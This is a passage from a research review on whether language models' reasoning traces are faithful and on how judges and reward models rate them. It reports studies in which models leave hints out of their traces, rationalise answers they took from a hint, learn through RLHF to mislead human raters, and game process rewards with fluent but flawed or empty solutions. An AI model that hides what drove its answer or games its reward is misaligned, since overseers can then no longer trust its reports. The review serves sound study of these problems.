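|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 58% | 55% |
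| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 68% | 40% |

The judges flagged about 90% of the faulty traces, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the sound ones, so their balanced accuracy on whole traces was only 0.67 for GPT-4.1, 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.77 for o4-mini. They were much more reliable when judging a single step, which again suggests that narrow questions produce better ratings.

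Plausible sentences were apparently also harder for o4-mini to reject than faulty equations. The errors it caught had more mathematical symbols than those it missed, which were more often in ordinary prose. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to use phrases such as "directly follows" in its explanation instead of checking the claim.

In another experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. Even when the researchers had removed 70% of the middle steps, or roughly two-fifths of the whole solution, average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3.

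The reference scores for this experiment came from GPT-4.1, not from people, so they aren't a firm standard. But GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges. With 70% of the middle steps missing, it gave an average score of 2.95 when it saw only the shortened solution and 2.17 when it could also see the original and the deleted steps. A capable reader may fill in missing steps without noticing and give the trace credit for them, which is a particular problem for ratings of sufficiency.

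### Different meanings of "faithful"

Mittal and Arike call a trace faithful if each step follows logically and no essential step is missing. In this report's terms, they measured trace validity and sufficiency. An editing process introduced the errors, so their judges could have scored perfectly without knowing how a model reached its answer. Mittal and Arike point out that FaithCoT-Bench uses a different notion of faithfulness.

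The difference can reverse the verdict on a trace, as it does for the bakery trace in which the model misreads the question and honestly calculates 22, and the one in which it takes 18 from a hint and fits a derivation to it.

| Meaning of "faithful" | False-premise trace | Hinted trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects the computation | yes | no |
| Shows no visible sign of rationalisation (FaithCoT-Bench) | probably | probably |
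| Every step follows and none is missing (C2-Faith) | no | yes |
| Agrees with the facts given (SpatialChain) | no | yes |

A finding that judges are good at detecting "unfaithful" reasoning in the C2-Faith sense is therefore not evidence that they would catch the hinted trace. They might even reject the honest mistake and approve the rationalisation.

The last meaning comes from *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). They asked models yes-or-no questions about where objects are in photographs, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each trace against a list of the objects and their positions. Human annotators also scored 198 of the traces, two to each trace, working independently and looking at the photograph. The two annotators' faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.44.

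This figure is a Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the traces. Unlike kappa and alpha, it isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 in FaithCoT-Bench. It also isn't equivalent to the alpha of 0.44 for the cogency of debate arguments, although the numbers happen to match, because one rater being consistently stricter lowers alpha but not a rank correlation.

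The judge's scores correlated with those of individual annotators at 0.49, while a perfect rater could reach about √0.44, or 0.66, by the earlier formula for noisy ratings. Sousa and colleagues therefore overstate the judge's performance when they conclude that it is at the ceiling set by human agreement. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of judge. Among the most accurate model's traces with right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave low faithfulness scores to 22% and GPT-5.6 to 47%.

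Researchers can disagree about which traces are faithful even when they study the same kind of unfaithfulness. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 traces in which a hint had led a model to change its answer, and labelled a trace faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A search for phrases that signal acknowledgement classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to check the remaining traces raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

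The disagreement was greatest for hints in which someone suggested an answer. In a typical trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the problem, and reports that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counted this as faithful because the trace mentions the professor, while Claude counted it as unfaithful because the trace presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. For these hints, the search and panel called 883 traces faithful that Claude did not, Claude called 2 faithful that the search and panel did not, and kappa was 0.06.

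Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading seems closer to faithfulness as defined here, because the hints pointed to wrong answers and the models had answered differently without them. If a model writes that it confirmed the professor's answer independently, its trace is misleading even though it mentions the professor.

The choice between these methods can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the phrase search and panel, which labelled 98.9% of its traces faithful, but seventh under Claude, which labelled 68.3% faithful. Young recommends that researchers publish their exact labelling method and apply at least two methods to the same traces.

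## Experiments on which written steps affect the answer

People who label traces as faithful or unfaithful judge them by how they look. In experiments, researchers can avoid relying on that judgement by changing something in the prompt, the trace or the model, then checking whether the answer changes too.

### Three kinds of intervention

In a *hint experiment*, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once with a suggested answer added. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether the trace mentions the suggestion. The hinted bakery trace would fail this test, because the model switched from 22 to 18 without mentioning the answer key.

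In a *text edit*, researchers stop the model partway through its trace, alter or delete a step, and let the model continue. One example was changing 42 to 43 in the sound bakery trace to see whether the answer drops to 17.

An *activation patch* changes the model's internal state without changing the text. As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in its context. Researchers could give the model a second version of the problem in which the neighbour gets 5 rolls, so that the trace reaches 43, and save the activations at "43". They would then run the original problem and replace the activations at "42" with the saved ones. If the model now answers 17 even though the trace still reads 42, its answer depends on the activations at that step.

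| Intervention | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The hint influenced the answer and the trace left it out | Whether the model also used the steps it wrote |
| Text edit | The model responds to the text at that point | Whether it relied on the original step, or ignored or repaired an edit that had no effect |
| Activation patch | The internal content at that step affects the answer | Whether the same information also reaches the answer by another route |

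### Hints that traces leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of hint experiment in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased models with cues such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct answers to the worked examples. The models' answers shifted, but their traces didn't mention the cause.

In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A rater who favours long arguments, as crowd workers did in studies of human debate, could therefore prefer the unfaithful traces.

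Young tested 12 newer open-weight reasoning models with hints that pointed to a wrong option, producing the 10,276 traces on which different labelling methods disagreed. By Claude Sonnet 4's labels, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint depended on the hint and ranged across models from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
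| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young's hints were more explicit and the labelling criteria were broader, so the increase doesn't show that the model became more faithful. Some switches to the hinted answer may also have been accidental. Any added text can change an answer, and a model that switches at random among the other three options will pick the hinted one a third of the time.

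Young found no consistent relationship between trace length and faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B had some of the shortest traces and ranked second in acknowledging hints, while OLMo-3-7B had the longest and ranked tenth. These comparisons are between models, so they don't rule out the 2025 finding that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones.

Hints in multiple-choice questions are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests a more realistic influence, information about the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model can see signs that the user is liberal or conservative. These signs appear in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model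 has to infer the preference.

Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the trace included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 open-weight models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference. Misunderstanding the preference is unlikely to be the main reason, because all 11 models that took a separate comprehension test identified it correctly more than 80% of the time.

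A trace can also express an intention that the model doesn't follow. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 makes a numerical estimate that can fall on the "good" or "bad" side of a threshold. The traces almost always expressed an intent to be unbiased, but the model frequently calculated an estimate on the bad side, then revised its assumptions until the result was on the good side. A rater who gave credit for the stated intention would overrate these traces, though one who compared the successive estimates might notice the pattern.

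### Incomplete or unfaithful

Some traces that fail a hint test may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested this objection on three small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* At least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. Replacing each failed trace with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the settings they tried, and 60% in one, so those answers depended on the trace.

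In another test, they trained the model to forget one written step and checked whether it then gave a different answer without any trace. For one Llama model, at least half of the failed traces they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a trace that never mentions the hint, as Bürger and colleagues found with medical diagnoses.

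Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is less convincing. They estimated the chance that at least one of 16 traces for the same question would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for a small Gemma model, which they take as evidence that its traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if a model mentions a hint in only 13% of its traces, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, and someone who reads a single trace will usually see no sign of the hint. For the two Llama models, the chance stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

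### Readers' guesses about which step mattered

To rate an argument for relevance, a reader has to judge which premises support which conclusions. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can also tell which sentences of a trace caused the model to write a later one.

In one study, researchers deleted one sentence at a time from traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school-level word problems. They then had the model rewrite a later sentence, always using its most probable next token to remove randomness. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

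They then wrote 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target, and showed how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

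One question illustrates much of the difficulty. The problem states that James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model begins a different sentence. The earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is the more obvious choice, but deleting it doesn't change the target, because the model can still read the length in the problem.

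A reader who chose the sentence with the number chose reasonably, because that sentence supports the target and so is relevant in the sense that argumentation scholars use. But the experiment measured what leads the model to write a particular sentence next. The result is good evidence that people can't infer this kind of influence from relevance. It is weaker evidence that people misjudge what the final answer depends on, because Levy and colleagues didn't test effects on the answer.

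Readers scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so something in those traces may have led readers to choose the wrong sentences.

### A step's text and its internal representation

A text edit can exaggerate how much a model relied on a step, because the model may just follow the altered text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patches on the same steps. Each problem was a chain of two to six facts about invented names. The model had to look up each fact in the prompt, write down the result and use it for the next lookup.

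Each step had its own version of the problem, with one fact changed so that the final answer was different and known in advance. An intervention counted as successful only if the model gave that answer. This is stricter than counting any change in the answer, since a patch could also change the answer by disrupting the model's computation.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gave the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |
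| Patch gave the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Patch, two-fact problems | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Patch, six-fact problems | 75–79% | 29.7% |

Patches at random positions in Qwen3-4B produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patches made after the model had answered never did. Most of the larger model's written steps therefore seem to affect its answers. The two methods differed most on the easiest problems, by 20.2 percentage points on problems with two facts compared with 6.6 on those with six. On an easy problem, the model may have another way to reach the answer but still follow an altered step.

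Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, but some of the gap could also exist because patching is a weaker intervention. When they patched the changed fact in the prompt itself, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time, less often than with a text edit. A patch at one layer also leaves the original activations in place at earlier layers.

The smaller model's written steps apparently mattered less on longer problems, which is surprising if those problems are harder to solve without writing. The researchers used only runs with correct answers in the required format, and the smaller model produced just 120 of these in 250 attempts, so its figures for long problems probably rest on few cases. Both models are small and from the same family, and the task, looking up invented names, is much simpler than most reasoning.

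### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues define two measures that a program can calculate for any trace. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) estimates how much the answer depends on the trace. The program cuts the trace off after each token *k*, makes the model answer immediately, and records *p*(*k*), the probability of the answer that the model originally gave. It compares this with *p*(*T*), the probability after all *T* tokens:

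CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p*(*k*), *p*(*T*))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose the model that wrote the hinted bakery trace gives 18 a probability of 0.99 before it writes anything. Cutting the trace short then makes almost no difference, so CIR is near 0. If the probability of 18 rises only after the trace reaches 42, CIR is much higher.

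*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) estimates whether the trace contains enough information to determine an answer. The program removes the answer from the trace, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to recover it twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two recovered answers match and 0 if they don't.

SR is similar to sufficiency in an argument, but it doesn't require the premises to be acceptable. The bakery trace that says "The bakery parted with most of them" would probably score 0, since nobody could get 18 from it without seeing the question. The false-premise trace would probably score 1, because it leads to 22 with or without the question.

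CIR is not a close measure of relevance. Every step of the hinted trace is relevant to the conclusion, even though the trace's CIR is near 0. CIR also gives one score to the whole text, so it can't identify an irrelevant sentence in an otherwise useful trace.

Yu and colleagues used the measures to study training that rewards correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and text manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, although accuracy generally improved. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR (0.17).

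On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well as the model that wrote one, so the trace probably wasn't needed. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire trace for a logic puzzle was "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

The declines weren't universal. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the theory that written steps matter most when a model can't solve the problem without them.

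The researchers found two ways to raise both CIR and SR. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then rewarded right answers as before. With 64 of these traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without them. The second way was to add either CIR or SR to the reward, which generally raised both and left final accuracy about the same. SR still rose when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the traces, so the model hadn't just learned to copy the question.

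They also checked whether traces with high scores looked better by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether each trace contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied vocabulary, but they did not use ratings of cogency. Traces with high CIR or SR were more likely to have all three features, especially concrete steps and calculations. The model trained with the added rewards wrote traces with more steps and calculations but less varied vocabulary than a model trained on o3-mini's examples.

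This is some evidence that ratings of concrete content may track causal importance better than ratings of style. However, the comparison doesn't control for length. For the smallest Qwen model, length correlated with CIR at 0.70 and with SR at 0.59, and a longer trace has more room for concrete steps. Task type could also explain some of the pattern, because geometry problems call for calculations and may be hard to solve without writing them down.

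### Right traces with wrong answers

A model can give a wrong answer even after its trace reaches the right conclusion. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times without new evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of wrong answers. When a correct answer first became wrong, another run of the same model read the trace without seeing the question and identified the answer the trace supported.

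In one case, the model correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but then answered D.

| Questions | Reasoning | Correct answers that became wrong | Trace still right at the first wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
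| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. But reasoning mainly made the model give in less often, which explains much of the contrast. Many of the remaining failures had a right trace. For the general-knowledge questions, multiplying the two percentages shows that the model gave a wrong answer after a right trace on about 6% of questions with reasoning on and 4% with it off. The trace and the answer were both wrong on about 6% of questions with reasoning on and 26% with it off.

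There are few failures, from 25 for GSM8K to 67 for general knowledge with reasoning on. The labels seem fairly reliable. When GPT-4o checked 100 traces that the first judge had marked as right despite a wrong answer, it agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

A rater who saw only the trace could reasonably give it a high score and expect a correct answer. Comparing the trace's conclusion with the answer would reveal the mismatch, but changing the answer to match the trace might not help. When the researchers had the model write a new answer this way, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on general knowledge and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. They suggest that traces written under pressure also contain the wrong option, which the model may then adopt.

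A model can also stick to its trace when new evidence contradicts it. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models write a trace from one version of a passage and then answer from another. In one example, the two versions gave different birthplaces for Jimmy Fallon. When three models continued directly from their old traces, they followed the new passage in 10% to 24% of these conflicts. When they received the same trace and passage as part of a new request, they followed the passage in 41% to 78%.

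Deleting the trace lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements. A deletion test can therefore show that a trace is useful without showing whether the model will follow it over contrary evidence.

In the same experiments, two Qwen models given only the last line of the trace scored within 2 percentage points of their accuracy with the whole trace. This raises a further difficulty for ratings of argument quality, because an answer may depend on the trace's conclusion and hardly at all on the argument for it, at least when the model reads an existing trace. The earlier steps could still have helped the model write that conclusion.

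### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help people predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

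The researchers generated up to ten related questions for each explanation and kept those that a reader could answer from it. *Precision* is the share of these questions for which the reader's prediction matched the model's answer. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made the models justify answers they hadn't given, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

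People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and its logic. The researchers compared four explanations for the same question, so differences in question difficulty couldn't produce a correlation. Plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated (Pearson 0.012, rank 0.021).

Noise probably can't explain this result. Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, and precision is a rough measure because only about six questions per explanation were usable. But even if precision had a reliability of only 0.2, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.11 under the earlier formula for noisy ratings. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can be convincing without being informative, though it comes from short explanations by two old models.

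Explanations can still be informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and five other models would then predict its judgement of a patient who differed in one or two respects. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

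gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 ÷ 0.30). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of user-facing explanations. Their results don't conflict with the near-zero correlation from 2023, because they didn't collect plausibility ratings, and explanations can contain useful information even if people can't tell which ones contain the most.

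In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Explanations can also miss causes that researchers did not plant. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After they were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

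A hint experiment wouldn't have tested for this influence, and success with hints may not carry over to such cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts's method for training more faithful explanations, which gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

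## Training experiments that reward trace quality

If developers reward a model for high ratings, it will learn to write whatever earns them. A rating that predicted correctness before training may then stop predicting it, as happened in the earlier example with Bayes' theorem.

### When people are the raters

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. They applied it to programming problems and questions about long passages, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

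After training, the outputs convinced people more often but were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. People with more time might have caught more errors. The study also tested finished answers and programs rather than reasoning traces, but a rater who skims a long trace is in much the same position.

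Model judges have a similar weakness. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording can raise the scores these judges give to otherwise unchanged mathematical solutions.

### TRACE as a reward

Kim and Yang used TRACE, their measure of argument structure, to train a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K's school-level math problems. The model attempted each problem four times, and the training algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the four.

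When TRACE was the only reward, the traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. The scoring rules explain why this pays. Consider a two-sentence answer to the bakery problem:

> 18 rolls remain. That is correct.

If the classifier labels the sentences as a claim and an evaluation, the trace gets a perfect score of 1, because both states are allowed and the transition between them is a good one. The sound trace, which works out the answer, scored 0.925.

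Kim and Yang then added a reward for length that rises quickly at first and levels off below 1:

length reward = (2 ÷ π) × arctan(0.2 × number of sentences)

A ten-sentence trace receives a reward of 0.70, and a forty-sentence trace receives 0.92. The model then wrote longer, well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. The experiments were preliminary, and the paper does not report how often either failure occurred.

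The third version also rewarded right answers:

reward = 2 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + TRACE + length reward

TRACE can't exceed 1 and the length reward is always below 1, so a wrong answer always earns less than 2 and a right one always earns more. A trace with a wrong answer therefore can't outscore one with a right answer, however well organised it is. Kim and Yang report that with this reward, the earlier failures were much less of a problem and accuracy rose.

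| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 74.8% | 55.8% |
| Right answers and length | 77.9% | 57.9% |
| Right answers, length and TRACE | 84.7% | 59.9% |

The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the 6.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were selected. The two-point gap on ARC-Challenge could be chance. Results also vary between training runs, and these come from one small model with no repeat runs.

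The comparison may also overstate TRACE's benefit. Kim and Yang describe the result as better than accuracy-only training, but their comparison run rewarded both accuracy and length, and the length reward could have held that model back. The algorithm takes the difference between each attempt's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of scores within the group. When all four attempts are right, only length separates their scores in the comparison run, so a slightly longer trace gets as much reinforcement as a right answer gets over a wrong one on a harder problem. A run with no length reward would show how much this matters.

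The paper also doesn't report whether TRACE still predicted correctness after training. Accuracy could have risen because the model learned useful habits, such as stating the relevant facts before drawing a conclusion, even if traces with right and wrong answers ended up with the same scores.

### How process reward models respond to edits

Process reward models seem better suited to training because they score steps for correctness instead of form. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, a Qwen model and Skywork, each with seven billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to edit existing solutions or their questions. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact, and four should have lowered the score. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

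| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add unnecessary words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove unnecessary words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

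Wording had little effect on either model's scores. The other edits had uneven effects, and Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average when a step contained an invented assumption. Some of the original solutions were probably faulty already, which would have left their scores less room to fall.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models are "fluency detectors" that don't verify reasoning. Their table doesn't fully support this, because changing a number in the question lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 even though the solution stayed just as fluent. They also write that Skywork reliably penalises solutions to unrelated questions while Qwen mostly doesn't, which is inconsistent with Qwen's larger average penalty. A safer conclusion is that both models detect some kinds of error and overlook others, so a model trained on their scores could learn to make the errors they overlook.

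### Training on process rewards alone

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 competition problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. They summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this summary combines two runs that failed in different ways.

In one run, a smaller Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters provided the reward, a score meant to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The model being trained had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

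To find out what had raised the score, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not have come from better reasoning, since a solution could keep its high score because it has more steps or attempts more sophisticated mathematics, even if the mathematics is wrong. The researchers also didn't rephrase the solutions from before training, so the experiment can't rule out that rephrasing lowers scores in general, though the earlier edits suggest this effect is small.

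The 43% seems to conflict with the earlier finding that rephrasing hardly changes scores. The earlier test used a larger Skywork model, which may be less sensitive to style. But both results could hold for the same reward model, because GPT-4o's rephrasings were ordinary variations in wording, whereas training pushes a model towards wording that the reward model scores highly. A rating can therefore be stable when ordinary text is rephrased and still reward style once a model trains on it.

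In the other run, the reward came from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each solution received the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the average reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model had stopped attempting the problems and responded to all of them with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains nothing false, so a rater who looks only for false steps has no reason to object. It fails on sufficiency because it gives no grounds for any answer. The physicists who labelled solutions by their first false statement also ignored missing steps, so their rule would make a poor reward.

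### Was there any accuracy to gain?

A model this small can solve very few AIME problems. The training algorithm can only reinforce solutions the model produces, so even a perfect rater would have almost no correct ones to reward. Accuracy would probably have stayed low whatever the reward. The experiment therefore can't show that process rewards would stop a more capable model from improving, or that they would damage one that already solves half the problems.

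The objection doesn't explain why the reward rose. A reliable rater should have kept giving wrong solutions low scores, leaving the average near its starting point. Instead, Skywork's estimates implied that more than 80% of solutions would succeed when almost none did. The runs are good evidence that training can push a process reward model's scores far from the truth, but weak evidence about how such training affects accuracy. Problems that the model solves about half the time would be a better test of the effect on accuracy.

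### Wrong steps with high scores

A tendency to accept wrong steps is one likely source of the inflated scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "overcredit bias". The table gives results for four process reward models and GPT-4o on PRMBench, which tests how well models rate steps.

| Rater | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
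|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Four of the five models accepted correct steps much more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. GenPRM-7B did the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias toward accepting steps to the training data. In the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a solution can go wrong after many good steps. A model trained to predict each step's label separately can do fairly well by accepting almost every step.

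They also work out what accepting wrong solutions does when a rater chooses among many samples. Suppose a share *p* of a model's solutions are right, and the rater accepts every right solution and a share α of the wrong ones. If the developer picks an accepted solution at random, the chance that it is right approaches

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)α)

as the number of samples grows. With *p* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, this limit is 46%. Reducing α to 0.2 raises it to 68%, but taking more samples can't raise it at all.

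Rejecting right solutions does less harm if the rater never accepts a wrong one. Such a rater could reject half the right solutions and still have an 80% chance of finding an acceptable one among 10 samples, and a 96% chance among 20. But real raters also accept some wrong solutions, so each right solution they reject raises the share of wrong ones among those they accept. Agrawal and colleagues are therefore too quick to treat wrongly rejected steps as mainly a loss of time.

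### Comparing steps instead of labelling them

The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the process reward model on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution. One is right and the other wrong, and the training pushes the right step's score above the wrong one's:

loss = −log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step)

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher and shrinks as the right step's score rises above it.

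The existing labels provided about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps at an earlier point. In the bakery problem, after "5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls", the right next step would be "The bakery parts with 38 + 4 = 42 of them" and the wrong one would be "That leaves 18", which is true but not yet supported by the earlier steps. This teaches the reward model something close to sufficiency, but it could also make the model reject a solution that legitimately skips an easy step. Training began with pairs that were easy to tell apart and moved on to harder ones.

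PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen reward model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The tradeoff was worthwhile, because the model went from being 1.4 times as likely to accept a right step as a wrong one to 1.9 times as likely. Most of the improvement required all the parts together. Training on the enlarged data with the usual separate labels lowered the acceptance of wrong steps only to 67.0%, and training on 12,000 pairs without the extra data lowered it to about 61%.

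The benefit was less clear on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The combined score for finding errors and recognizing error-free solutions rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on a set of olympiad problems.

Agrawal and colleagues then used each version of the reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the language model's accuracy after training.

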